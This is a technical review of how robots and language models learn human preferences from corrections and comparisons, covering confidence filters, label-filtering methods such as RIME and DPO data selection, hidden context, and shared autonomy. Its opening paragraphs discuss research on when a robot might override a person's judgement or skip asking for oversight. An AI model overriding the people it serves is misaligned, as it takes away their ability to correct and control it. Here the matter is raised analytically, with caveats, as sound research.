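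Tong's *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) gives a robot arm the private information. It builds on *The Oversight Game* (2025), where the robot chooses between acting and asking while the human chooses between trusting and overseeing. In Tong's example, a warehouse robot is about to pull an item off a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, which makes the grasp worth −840. With a sound bracket it would be worth 430. The operator can't see the bracket and thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so she values the grasp at 49 on average and would let it go ahead even if the robot asked. Asking lowers the payoff by 100, and since the robot expects it to change nothing, it doesn't ask, and will probably bring the stack down. If the operator instead took a question as a sign of danger, she would stop the grasp,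 and by Tong's figures their average payoff would be 96 higher.

These results give the strongest grounds for sometimes putting the robot's judgement before the person's. But in both examples the robot knows a specific fact that the person doesn't, about a piece of code or a bracket. An arm carrying a cup might also know such a fact, if its cameras show a pan of hot oil on the side she is pushing towards. If the arm simply can't explain her push, it has learned nothing about the room that she doesn't know, and its failure suggests that she knows something it has missed.

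Garber and colleagues also ask why it matters if a robot ignores a person when doing so maximises her payoff. Part of their answer is that the payoff function may leave out things she cares about, since most ways of writing one down limit what it can express. A robot that overrides her to maximise it could then be working against her. For example, an arm that scores its path by height, speed and distance from a laptop doesn't account for its distance from the woman beside it, even when she is trying to keep it away from her.

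## When the robot misjudges what it can explain

A robot can choose between discarding and obeying an unexplained push only if it recognises that the push is unexplained. It can fail to do so when a push about a feature it lacks happens to look like a sensible way of changing a feature it has. This missed gap leads the robot to learn a preference that nobody holds. The robot can also raise a false alarm when someone pushes about a feature it has but in a way that looks inefficient, and it then ignores a person it could have understood.

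### A laptop that stands in for a person

In their study of demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues found cases where the robot missed gaps in what it could explain. One task had people keep the cup away from their bodies. In one version, the robot rightly had low confidence in every preference. In another, people started from a different position, and their 12 paths fell into two groups.

Although everyone was following the same instruction, some people took the shortest route that cleared their bodies and ignored the laptop on the table. The robot couldn't explain these paths and gave them a low β. Other people's paths also stayed well clear of the laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence that the laptop was all they cared about. When the researchers combined all 12 demonstrations, the laptop was still the leading explanation, but the robot was less confident in it than when people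 really had been avoiding the laptop.

Bobu and colleagues consider both inferences reasonable, since a robot that avoids the laptop may end up doing what the person wanted anyway. But this works only while the laptop and the person stay where they are. If someone puts the laptop away, the robot has no reason to keep the cup away from the person. If she moves to the other side of the table and the laptop stays, avoiding it could send the cup towards her.

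The same thing can happen with a push. Suppose a laptop sits at the elbow of the woman with the cup, so that moving the cup away from her body also moves it away from the laptop. Her push has a squared size of 10, and the smallest push that would have moved the cup as far from the laptop has a squared size of 9. For the laptop feature, β̂ is then 7 / (2 × 1) = 3.5, the same as for the person who pushed almost straight down to lower the cup. The filter still protects the table weight, because her push was a poor way to lower the cup, but it lets the robot conclude that she is worried about the laptop.

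### Why richer models miss more

Bobu and colleagues call this perhaps the biggest limitation of their method. They expect it to be worse in more expressive hypothesis spaces, where some preference may fit almost any single input.

The earlier example with three motions shows why. The robot knew about height and the laptop, and it flagged motion c because no mixture of the two made c the best choice. Now give the robot a third feature, speed, and suppose that c happens to be the slowest motion:

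| Motion | Height cost | Laptop cost | Speed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

The woman chooses c, as before, because it keeps the cup away from her body. The robot starts by giving equal probability to "only the table matters", "only the laptop matters" and "only speed matters", and equal probability to β = 5 and β = 0.1. If only speed mattered and β were 5, she would choose c 99% of the time. So the robot becomes 66% sure that she cares about speed, and it raises no flag. If she makes the same choice again, it becomes 84% sure.

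A different situation exposes the mistake. Suppose that on another day the motion that avoids her body is fast and the other two are slow, with the other costs unchanged. She again chooses the motion that avoids her body. Neither speed nor anything else the robot knows about can explain this choice. After one choice of each kind, the low β has at least 97% of the belief whichever preference the robot assumes, so the robot raises the flag. Its belief in each of the three preferences returns to between 31% and 35%.

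A neural network that learns its own features can represent far more preferences than this robot can, so it is more likely that one of them will fit a single push by accident. Bobu and colleagues point out that such a model already needs a lot of varied data to learn preferences, and that detecting when it can't represent a person's preference will too. Each input might fit some preference the model can represent, but with enough variety, no single one will fit all the inputs.

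An assistive arm may not get much variety, because it serves one person who sits in the same chair at the same table and probably objects to the same part of the motion each day. Those repeated pushes are like the woman choosing c twice, which made the robot more confident in the wrong answer. The online filter also evaluates each push separately, so it would not detect that no single explanation fits both Monday's push and Thursday's.

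Milli and colleagues' advice to err towards too many features has a drawback. Their simulated robot coped well with irrelevant features, but it also had all the relevant ones. If a relevant feature is missing, each irrelevant one gives the robot another way to wrongly explain corrections that concern the missing feature.

### Lowering the cup too gently

False alarms occurred when Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup close to the table on its way down from the shelf, even though the robot had a feature for exactly that. The feature adds up distances along the whole path, so the best-scoring path immediately drops the cup to just above the tabletop and then slides it along at that height.

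Most people lowered the cup gradually, as they would a cup of coffee. The robot rates this motion poorly because it penalizes the cup's distance from the table, summed over the points of the path. In an invented path of ten points that starts 40 cm above the table, the distances add up to 200 cm if the cup descends evenly, but only 60 cm if it reaches the table by the third point. The robot therefore penalizes the smooth path more than three times as much as the abrupt one, although few people would call it a worse way to carry coffee.

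The robot could not identify the right preference from a single demonstration. For the one that the researchers plotted, its belief leaned towards preferences that weighted the table heavily, but none stood out clearly. When they combined all 12 demonstrations, the robot identified the right preference with a reasonably high β.

Pooling worked here because the right preference, though it fitted each path imperfectly, still fitted better than the others, and small advantages add up over 12 demonstrations. In the task with the two groups of paths, pooling made the robot less sure about the laptop because people's paths disagreed. But agreement doesn't prove that the robot has understood, because if all 12 people had happened to steer clear of the laptop, pooling would have made the robot more certain of a preference that none of them had expressed. A single user's demonstrations would also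 share that person's habits, so pooling them would probably cancel out fewer errors than pooling demonstrations from 12 people.

Bobu and colleagues mention that features learned by a complex model, and unintuitive features such as the total energy of a system, could be even harder to demonstrate. A designer who replaces hand-written features with learned ones could therefore get both more missed gaps and more false alarms.

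### Tremor, weakness and limited reach

Bobu and colleagues' formula for β̂ suggests how some motor impairments would affect the filter, although they did not set out to study impairments.

Suppose someone with a tremor wants the cup lower, and the robot has the table feature. His downward push has a squared size of 2, and his shaking adds a sideways force with a squared size of 8, for a total of 10. A clean push of 2 would have lowered the cup as much, so β̂ is 7 / (2 × (10 − 2)), or about 0.44. The woman's push in the first example received the same value for the table feature, even though she was protecting her body and he is asking for a change that the table feature describes.

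A tremor moves the hand back and forth, so averaging the force over about a second might cancel much of it. But the robot in the user study updated from a single force reading, so how well it interpreted a correction from someone with a tremor could depend on which way their hand was moving at that instant.

A weak grip may lower β̂ by spoiling a person's aim, but the formula also gives gentler pushes a higher β̂. If the woman with the cup pushed half as hard, her sideways push would have a squared size of 2.5 and the best alternative 0.5. Her β̂ for the table would rise from 0.44 to 1.75, so the filter would be more likely to treat her push as a request about the table. A gentle push also bends the path less, so the robot would learn less from each one, but a frail person could still be more exposed to missed gaps than a strong one.

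Limited reach creates a different problem, because the robot compares each push with pushes the person may be unable to make. Say the man at lunch wants the fork lower but can only reach the arm from the side. He pushes as well as he can, with a squared size of 10. The robot calculates that a push straight down with a squared size of 2 would have been enough, so β̂ is again 0.44. If the smallest push he could have managed from his chair has a squared size of 9, accounting for his reach would raise β̂ to 3.5, because his push was close to the best available to him.

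### Choices the person never had

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied this kind of mistake in general. A robot that learns from someone's choice has to assume what the alternatives were. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one she notices. The shop also has a cheaper packet with more peanuts. If the robot assumes she considered both, it infers that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

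They tested the consequences on four simulated grids, where a person demonstrates a route and the robot works out how she feels about lava and about time spent walking. For each type of mistake they ran 24 cases and measured regret, here the reward that the robot loses compared with a robot that knows the person's true options. Median regret was zero for every type, so the mistake often made no difference to what the robot did. The averages varied a great deal:

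| The robot's list of the person's options | Mean regret |
|---|---|
| has everything she can do plus extras, and she can do the best option | −0.04 |
| has everything she can do plus extras, and the best option is one of the extras | 0.23 |
| has extras, including the best option, but leaves out some things she can do | 2.06 |

A few very bad cases account for the last figure, the worst with a regret of 24.7. For example, a simulated person can only choose between two long routes through lava, and she picks the slightly better one. The robot wrongly thinks she also turned down shorter routes with less lava. Since her route is the worst of those it considers, it infers that she wants to walk as far as possible through as much lava as possible.

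Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err towards assuming that people have many options, because leaving out real ones makes the disasters more likely. That advice suits a robot like theirs, which learns from everything with β fixed, but it has a drawback for a robot with a correction filter. The more pushes the robot thinks a person could have made, the more likely it is to find one that would have taken less effort, and the lower β̂ becomes. If the robot assumed that the man at lunch could reach every part of the arm, it would avoid some wild inferences but dismiss more of the corrections he intended.

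These were small route-finding simulations in which the person always picked her best available option, so the results are little guide to how large the effect would be for a real arm. The pattern still matters for someone with limited movement, because a designer might assume he can make an efficient push that he can't and overlook some of the awkward ones that he can, which is the combination that did worst.

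### What a low β leaves open

A low β means that the robot's set of possible preferences, combined with its model of how people act on them, doesn't explain a push. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell whether the set or the model is wrong. The woman with the cup has a preference missing from the set, while the man with a tremor has one that is included but doesn't push the way the noisily rational model predicts.

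The two faults call for opposite responses, so a filter that treats them the same way will be wrong about one of them. If the preference is missing, the robot should keep its existing weights, however often the person pushes. If the model of behaviour is wrong, the person is trying to change those weights, and the robot should learn from her pushes, perhaps slowly and with a better model.

Improving the model of behaviour helps, but it won't remove the ambiguity. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such models will always contain errors. A full account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and behavioural psychology. Most learning systems instead assume that people act optimally, with some simple form of noise. They usually also assume that people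 are risk-neutral and discount the future at a constant rate, though psychologists have evidence against both assumptions.

A slightly wrong model of behaviour could lead a robot to infer slightly wrong preferences or badly wrong ones, and the difference matters in practice. Skalse and Abate derive exact conditions for how far people can depart from the standard models before the inferred preferences become faulty. They also review earlier experiments in which a wrong model caused large errors in what the system inferred, and a more accurate model reduced them. Those experiments are mildly encouraging for a designer who wants to model a tremor.

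Skalse and Abate describe an impossibility result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that applies if the robot tries to learn a person's preferences and her way of acting at the same time. If a system learns both from the same behaviour and favours simple explanations, some of the solutions open to it will always be degenerate ones that fit the behaviour without capturing what the person wants. Judging from a single push alone, the woman may want the cup further away and be pushing well, want it lower and be pushing badly, or even want it higher and reliably push the wrong way.

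Situational confidence is a very limited version of learning both, since the robot can adjust only β in its model of her behaviour. It can change its estimate of how randomly she acts, but it can't represent that she shakes, tires easily or can't reach the far side of the arm.

A series of pushes might help separate some of these cases. A tremor should scatter the errors in different directions, while a missing feature should make them point the same way each time. But limited reach would do the same, so a consistent pattern wouldn't show that the robot lacks a feature.

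People also change as they get used to a robot. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) analyses what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning to act well. If the observer can assume only that her average loss per step shrinks towards zero, it can learn which action is best for her, but no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of how much she values the other actions. If she instead chooses noisily, using estimates that converge on the true values, the observer can recover those values. So how much a robot could learn from a new user's clumsy first pushes depends on what it can safely assume about how she is learning, and the pushes may not show which assumption is right.

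### When people step in

The filter accounts for how a person pushes but not when. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) tested whether the timing carries information of its own. The study used recordings of 120 people supervising an arm that put shaped blocks into matching holes, with 7,435 attempts and 3,585 corrections. The arm sometimes headed for the wrong hole or slightly missed the right one. Participants believed the arm was learning from them, but it followed fixed plans.

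The researchers trained a neural network to predict whether and when a person would intervene. One version used seven measures of the motion, such as how directly the arm was heading for the goal and how much its direction changed. The other used only a measure of efficiency, based on the noisily rational model. The first version predicted corrections better across 200 random splits of the data. Predictions of later corrections got worse without efficiency, so it did matter, but it was only part of what prompted people to step in.

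This is direct evidence that a simple noisily rational model leaves out some of what people respond to. It doesn't test the model in the filter, though, because the efficiency measure included only path length and the network predicted whether people would intervene, whereas β̂ depends on the force of the push.

Wang and colleagues then used timing to infer where the person wanted the block to go. At the start of a correction, the robot knew only where the person had grabbed the gripper and which way she was moving it. Adding timing at that point improved the estimate for corrections made within the first 90% of the motion, but made it worse when the latest corrections were included. Timing also didn't help once the correction was over, because people usually let go very close to the goal, so the robot could infer the goal from where they let go.

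An assistive arm is mostly in the situation where timing helped, since it gets a brief push and has to guess the rest. If the woman pushes whenever the arm reaches the same spot beside her, whatever its height, the timing suggests that height isn't her concern. The study didn't test this kind of case, because its robot had to find a location on a board and could represent every location.

### Better than before, but not the best

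A robot might avoid many false alarms if it didn't expect corrections to be nearly as efficient as possible. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald assume only that the person prefers what she did to what the robot was about to do. A push spoiled by a tremor could fail the filter's test but still improve the path.

Each correction gives the robot two kinds of comparison. For the period after the person steps in, Wang and Fitzgerald match the corrected path with the path it replaced at 30 points and treat the corrected path as better at each one. For the period before, the most successful version of their method assumes that the person thought the robot's behaviour was getting steadily worse, so each moment was better than the next. A version in which the person's opinion rises to a peak and then falls did less well. The robot learns a score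 for its behaviour that agrees with as many of the comparisons as possible.

In the tests Wang and Fitzgerald used to choose between versions, comparisons from after the intervention gave the best estimates of the person's goal. Comparisons from before it were better for predicting when she would step in, with an average error of 0.94 seconds against 1.18. A model that combined the two kinds did well at both tasks. It did about as well on people whose corrections it had not seen in training, which matters for an arm that has to serve a new user. The tests covered only these predictions, and no robot changed its behaviour as a result.

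Even this weaker assumption can fail, since in Teegavarapu and colleagues' tests people's actions were often no better than the robot's. Comparisons also don't help when the robot misses a gap in its features. The unfiltered rule already compares the bent path with the old one, which is how the woman's push changed the table weight. A robot that correctly ranks her path as better, but has no feature for her body, will still attribute the improvement to whatever it can measure.

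The flexibility that made Wang and Fitzgerald's method work may even hide such gaps. When the score was a simple weighted sum of features, like the costs in the robots that learn from pushes, the average error in the inferred goal was 1.57 for the comparisons from after the intervention, where 0 is a perfect match. With a neural network, the error fell to 0.07. The network was much better at finding a score that fitted people's corrections, but a model that can do this is also more likely to find a score that fits a correction about something it can't represent.

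## Rejecting feedback that contradicts the current estimate

Someone who can't push a robot arm efficiently may still be able to watch two short clips of it and pick the better one. Many robots learn from such choices, which researchers call labels. A neural network scores each clip, and training adjusts the network until the chosen clips score higher than the rejected ones. Because people sometimes pick the wrong clip, some methods drop any label to which the network assigns a low probability, or flip it so that it counts as a choice of the other clip.

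A label filter rejects a choice that disagrees with what the network has learned so far, even if another preference would explain the choice perfectly. It is easy to confuse with the filter that Bobu and colleagues built, which is meant to reject a push when no preference the robot can represent would explain it.

### One label and two tests

Suppose clip A shows an arm carrying a cup low across a laptop, and clip B shows it taking a higher path around the laptop. The network has learned from earlier choices to favour low paths, and it scores A 2.9 points above B. In the Bradley-Terry model, which is the noisily rational model for a choice between two options, the probability that the person picks B is

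1 / (1 + exp(2.9)) ≈ 5%

She picks B, and a filter that drops every label with a probability below 10% discards her choice. But the same network with different settings could score B 2.9 points above A, which would give her label a probability of 95%. Her choice, like motion b in the earlier example, is surprising but has an explanation. The filter drops the label because it contradicts the current estimate, even though that contradiction is evidence that the estimate is wrong.

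A test against every possible setting would hardly ever reject a single label, but it could reject several together. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no scores fit all three preferences. That person still may not have made a mistake, since *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) traces such cycles to people judging different comparisons by different attributes.

### How RIME sorts labels

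*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes a label filter for robots that learn from comparisons. The filter uses loss to measure how badly a label fits. Loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the label. A label given a probability of 90% has a loss of about 0.1, and the label for clip B has a loss of about 3. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors, so a high loss during training suggests that a label is wrong.

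How high is too high depends on how well the network fits the labels it already trusts. Let ρ be the highest loss among the labels that RIME used at its last update. If ρ is 0.1, the network gave each of them at least 90%. Had someone flipped one of those labels, the network would have given the flipped version at most 10%, for a loss of at least −ln(1 − e^−ρ), or about 2.35. RIME uses a close approximation to this figure and adds some slack:

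threshold = −ln ρ + ρ/2 + m × s

Here s is the standard deviation of the losses, and m shrinks from 3 to 1 during training. The slack is needed because the robot's behaviour changes, and even a correct label can have a high loss when the clips show something new. If s were 0.5 and ρ stayed at 0.1, the threshold would start at 3.85 and end at 2.85. The label for clip B would be kept early in training but discarded later.

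RIME trains on the labels whose loss is below the threshold, flips those with a loss above 6.9 (a probability below one in a thousand), and leaves out the ones in between. It then recalculates ρ from the labels it just used. It repeats the sorting at every update, so a label left out now can return later.

The derivation treats ρ as an upper bound on the loss for correct labels, but RIME computes ρ from the loss on all accepted labels, including those it flipped. In practice, RIME therefore treats a label as correct if it agrees with what the network has already accepted.

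In the main tests, a program labelled clips from six simulated tasks by their true reward and flipped up to 30% of the labels at random. Averaged over five error rates, an arm trained with RIME succeeded in pressing a button 86% of the time, against 50% for PEBBLE, the method RIME adds its filter to. The RIME-trained arm swept a ball into a hole 52% of the time against 19%, and hammered in a screw 42% of the time against 26%. RIME also did better on two of the three walking tasks. When none of the labels were wrong, it did about as well as its rivals.

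Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no robotics background to label clips of a simulated one-legged robot, telling them only that it should learn to do backflips. With 100 labels, RIME learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. The researchers counted nearly 40% of the students' labels as wrong, but they judged the labels against a reward function that experts wrote, so a label could count as wrong just because the student had a different idea of a good backflip.

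*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports even more disagreement for a simulated hand manipulating a pen. People's labels contradicted the task's reward in 55% of pairs in one dataset and 60% in the other. The paper treats this as noise, but random labels would contradict the reward only about half the time. People may have been judging something the reward doesn't measure.

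### Filtering preferences for language models

Developers train language models on similar comparisons, in which people or other models choose between two answers to a prompt. Many use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on these choices without a separate reward network. For each pair, DPO calculates a margin from how much training has raised the probability of the preferred answer compared with the rejected one. If the margin is negative, training has shifted the model towards the rejected answer, and the loss is high.

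Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, use this loss as a filter. They split the data in half, train a model on each half, and use each model to measure the loss on the half it hasn't seen. They do this three times, average the results, and train the final model on the 50% of pairs with the lowest loss. They tested two small models on a standard benchmark. The share of answers that beat GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 12.5% to 28.9% for Mistral-7B and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama-3-8B. Longer answers account for some of this improvement. After correcting for length, the gains are 12.0 and 6.7 percentage points, down from 16.4 and 9.8.

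The discarded labels don't seem to have been mostly wrong, because performance still fell when Gao and colleagues flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs instead of removing them. Many may still have been wrong, since an even mix of right and wrong labels could give the same result. They also found that a 3-billion-parameter model did best on the easiest 64% of the data, while a 14-billion-parameter model did best on the easiest 81%. About a sixth of the pairs therefore seem to have been too hard for the smaller model but useful to the larger one. For those pairs, a high loss reflected the model's limits, much as a low β can reflect a feature that a robot lacks.

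*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) instead keeps the hard pairs, those with a small margin, and often matches the results of training on the full dataset with far fewer examples. The two findings are compatible, because a small margin means that the model scores both responses almost equally, while the highest losses come from pairs where it scores the rejected response much higher.

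Flipping a label is riskier than dropping it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) keeps pairs whose labels agree with its reward models and flips the rest. The researchers report high agreement between these decisions and human preferences. When they repeated the check with two other strong reward models, separately and combined, people agreed with 69% to 72% of the kept labels but only 57% to 61% of the flips. By that measure, about four in ten flips replaced a good label with a bad one.

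### Preferences that look like errors

Suppose the man at lunch prefers the fork to come from the side when his sister visits, so that he can see her, and from the front on other days. She comes to one lunch in 20. He labels a pair of clips after each meal, and the network cannot detect whether she was there. If it learns exactly how often he chooses each clip, it will give his choice on the days she visits a probability of 5%, the same as before, although this time it is not mistaken about the frequencies.

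*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the model's input. It can be a circumstance, such as the sister's visit, or the identity of the person choosing. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthier families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less.

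Suppose hearing about the grant is worth 10 to a low-income student and −1 to anyone else, and 20% of users have low incomes. Mentioning it is worth 1.2 on average, but 80% of the labels are for leaving it out. Comparisons record which answer people prefer but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning ranks each option by its average probability of beating the others, a voting rule known as the Borda count. They also prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone.

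Filtering out labels makes this worse. One of the rival methods in Cheng and colleagues' tests drops up to 30% of labels, starting with those that have the highest losses. If the grant were the only question, that would remove every label from the low-income students. The remaining labels would all agree, so the network would predict with near certainty that users don't want to hear about the grant. RIME's flipping rule could then turn the low-income students' labels into votes against mentioning the grant.

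Real disagreements often come from differences in taste. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people labelled each pair of answers. Annotators disagreed on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other, not counting slight preferences. After checking a sample by hand, the researchers judged that over 75% of disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. Standard reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. A filter that uses such a model would have little basis for telling a difference in taste from a mistake.

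In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) tracked the margins of two small language models during DPO training on synthetic opinion data. Margins for majority opinions rose, while those for minority opinions stayed negative and fell further. The researchers didn't test a filter, but one based on loss would tend to reject more minority labels as training went on.

Misreading doesn't seem to explain all such disagreement either. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), annotators highlighted the words that led them to call a post hateful or merely offensive. Annotators who chose different labels highlighted much the same words, with an average overlap of 0.586, compared with 0.568 for those who chose the same label.

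Some labels are unreliable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 cases in which a person rated the same answer twice and gave scores 15 to 90 points apart. The researchers searched for inconsistent cases, so the count is weak evidence of how common they are, but such cases show why developers want a filter.

An improbable label doesn't reveal its cause. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that identifying the different types of people behind a set of choices requires rankings of at least three answers, not just pairwise choices. Some developers reject labels that contradict a model, but others keep them for that reason. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains a model of a minority's preferences by keeping the labels that a general reward model contradicts and dropping the ones it agrees with.

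### What random flips leave out

In RIME's main tests, one reward function produced all the correct labels, and a random process produced all the wrong ones. The simulation included no minority preferences and no reasons that the network couldn't detect. Every label that contradicted the true reward was therefore an error, and a filter that removed all such labels would have scored perfectly.

Random flips are also a fairly mild problem. If 30% of labels are flipped, 70% still favor the better clip, so even an unfiltered network should learn the right order with enough labels. On the button task with 30% errors, doubling the number of labels from 10,000 to 20,000 raised RIME's success rate from 39% to 80%. But hidden context can make most labels favor the wrong option, as with the grant, and more labels of the same kind then only reinforce the error.

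Random flips are also as likely on easy comparisons as on hard ones. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) points out that this creates labels "that no reward function can explain", whereas a noisy but unbiased person makes mistakes mostly on close comparisons. A flipped label on an easy pair is easier for the filter to detect.

Careless people's errors aren't random either. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested common methods for removing unreliable annotators on two datasets with known spammers. These methods remove people rather than single labels, but most are based on a similar assumption that unusual answers are bad. They were far better at detecting simulated spammers who clicked at random than those who always gave the same answer. Most real spammers were indistinguishable from other annotators, and the identifiable ones tended to repeat the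 same answers. The methods often removed sincere people who disagreed with the majority, and worked best when they removed fewer than 5% of annotators.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that simulated noise may differ from human noise. They also tried other simulated labellers, including one that gave more weight to the end of each clip, and RIME did well with these too. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) makes the chance of a flip depend on the content of each pair, which is more realistic. But it still assumes that everyone shares one underlying preference and that outside factors corrupt it. To test the objection, a study would need to use labellers who want different things and check whose labels the method keeps.

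### How an early error protects itself

Suppose that in the cup and laptop example, the network initially gives a 95% probability that the person prefers the low path across the laptop, but she actually wants the arm to avoid the laptop. Over the next 100 such pairs of clips, she picks the path around it 90 times and clicks the wrong clip 10 times. A filter that drops labels to which the network gives less than a 10% probability rejects the 90 correct labels and keeps the 10 mistakes. Training on those mistakes raises the probability the network gives to the low path, and if it passes 99.9%, RIME's rule would flip the 90 correct labels so that they also favor the low path. Without a filter, the 90 correct labels would soon have corrected the error, despite the 10 mistakes.

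A network that wrongly accepts a label trains on it, fits it better, and so tends to accept it again. *SemiNLL* (2020) calls this confirmation bias. The problem is worst for rare cases. In classification experiments with unreliable labels, *Understanding and Mitigating the Bias in Sample Selection* (2024) found that repeated selection made the data more unbalanced and increased selection errors for the rarest categories.

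The correction filter is less prone to this because β̂ doesn't depend on the current weights. Those weights affect learning only through the adjustment in w.

Re-sorting the labels at each update gives RIME a way back, but only if the labels it has kept lead the network to change its estimate. RIME therefore also tries to avoid a bad start. Before any labels arrive, it trains the network to reward unfamiliar situations, so that the first judgements don't rest on random scores. Cheng and colleagues tested this "warm start" and the filter separately, with 30% of labels flipped:

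| | Walking: reward, 1,000 labels | Button: success, 20,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 431 | 22% |
| Warm start only | 483 | 26% |
| Filter only | 457 | 65% |
| Both | 741 | 80% |

With only 1,000 labels, the filter had almost no effect without the warm start. This result is an average over five runs that varied widely, but it fits the researchers' explanation that a network trained on little data can't yet identify wrong labels. That could be a problem for an assistive arm with one user, who is unlikely to label even 1,000 pairs. The backflip experiment succeeded with 100 labels, but every student was teaching the same well-defined trick.

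## Alternatives to discarding: asking, returning control and learning the missing feature

Low confidence means that a robot's features don't account for what a person did. The robot can discard the input, or obey it as Milli and colleagues recommend. Neither response helps it learn the missing feature, so the woman with the cup will have to push the arm away again next time.

When a robot has low confidence in its explanation of a correction, it can ask the person for more information, return control or try to learn the missing feature instead of discarding the correction. These options require very different amounts of effort from the person, which matters when the person has little strength.

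### A learning rule that tolerates clumsy pushes

The least demanding change is to the learning rule itself, because the person goes on pushing as before. StROL works this way. Mehta and colleagues treat learning as a system that should settle at θ*, the weights the person actually wants. A push belongs to the "basin of attraction" if it moves the robot's estimate closer to θ*. They find the conditions for this with Lyapunov analysis, a method engineers use to prove that a system settles. For a single step of the unfiltered rule, the condition works out as

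2(θ − θ*) · (Φ_new − Φ_old) > α‖Φ_new − Φ_old‖²

A push improves the robot's estimate only if it changes the features in roughly the right direction, and not by too much. In the earlier example where the robot has a feature for the woman's body, her push moved the body weight from 0 to 0.6 and the table weight from 0.2 to 0.5. If she wants 0.6 and 0.2, the table weight is now wrong, but the overall estimate is 0.3 away from what she wants, down from 0.6. If her hand had dropped further and lowered the table total by 7 instead of 3, the table weight would have risen to 0.9, and the estimate would have ended up further from what she wants than it was before the push.

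StROL enlarges the basin with its learned adjustment, which the designer can base on a guess at what people are likely to want, a model of how they push, or both. If people who push the arm sideways usually want it farther from their bodies, the adjustment could cancel most of the accidental change to the table weight. The robot can then still learn from a clumsy push that a filter might have discarded.

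This requires no effort from the person, but it can't add a feature that nobody listed. If the robot has no feature for the woman's body, its table weight of 0.2 is already right and any change makes it worse. The basin is empty. The adjustment could at best cancel the whole update, which amounts to discarding the push.

### Handing control back

A robot that shares control with a person can do harm even if it learns nothing from her, because it keeps steering towards whichever goal it infers she has. In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021), the robot helps less when it can't explain the person's steering.

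Their robot keeps a list of intents, each with its own cost function. For reaching a point, the cost is the distance to that point, summed along the path. For pouring, a neural network computes it. The robot takes the person's motion so far, adds the cheapest way of finishing from there, and compares the result with the cheapest motion from the start. The difference is the cost she has wasted if that intent is really hers. Its confidence in the intent is then

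β̂ = tk / (2(c + wasted cost))

where t is the number of time steps so far, k is the number of dimensions in the robot's action, and c is a constant that stops the estimate from becoming infinite. This closely resembles the correction filter's formula, but it measures a whole stretch of motion instead of the force at one instant, so a single slip should matter less.

The person's share of control is 1/β̂ for the most likely intent, up to a maximum of 100%. For a robot with seven joints that has watched ten time steps, β̂ is 5 if c and the wasted cost add up to 7, so the person keeps 20% of the control. If they add up to 70, β̂ is 0.5 and she has all of it. When β̂ is below a threshold for every intent on the list, the robot asks for demonstrations, learns a new cost function from them and adds it to the list.

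Zurek and colleagues first had an expert steer a simulated JACO arm from a keyboard in three tasks. The robot knew the goal in one. In the other two, the expert moved the arm to a goal missing from the robot's list or poured from a cup at an unknown spot. In both of these, the robot's confidence stayed so low that the expert kept full control. A standard method, which fixes β at 1 and helps more as the arm nears the predicted goal, pulled the arm towards a known goal near the route.

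A third method, which bases its help on the probability of the most likely goal, did even worse. Both goals were wrong, but one explained the motion better than the other, so its probability quickly rose to 1 and the person's share of control fell to zero.

Eleven people then tried the same tasks, also in the simulator because of the pandemic. Ten were men, all were aged 20 to 30, and most had technical backgrounds. When the robot knew the goal, participants pressed fewer keys than without help (p < 0.0001) and followed the intended path more closely (p = 0.0013). Zurek and colleagues also tested whether their method was worse than the standard one. They ruled out a disadvantage larger than 0.065 in effort or 0.26 in error, but don't explain why those margins are small enough to ignore. The correction filter's user study had no such test.

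On the unfamiliar tasks, people needed less effort (p = 0.0005) and made smaller errors (p = 0.005) than with the standard method. They did about as well as with no help, as one would expect if the robot had stopped helping. Each person then gave five demonstrations of each new task. With the robot's help, they then needed less effort on both tasks than when steering alone, but they weren't more accurate at reaching the new goal. People rated the robot's understanding and usefulness poorly on these tasks until it had learned them.

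So the robot can learn an intent that nobody listed, provided that it measures whatever the intent depends on, but the person has to do the task unaided several times. Students at a keyboard could manage that, but a man in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study expected to need 45 minutes for one bite of fruit, so five demonstrations would take him nearly four hours. Zurek and colleagues also warn that an operator who pursues a known intent with very noisy input could look like someone attempting a new one. A person with a severe tremor might therefore lose the robot's help on tasks it already knows.

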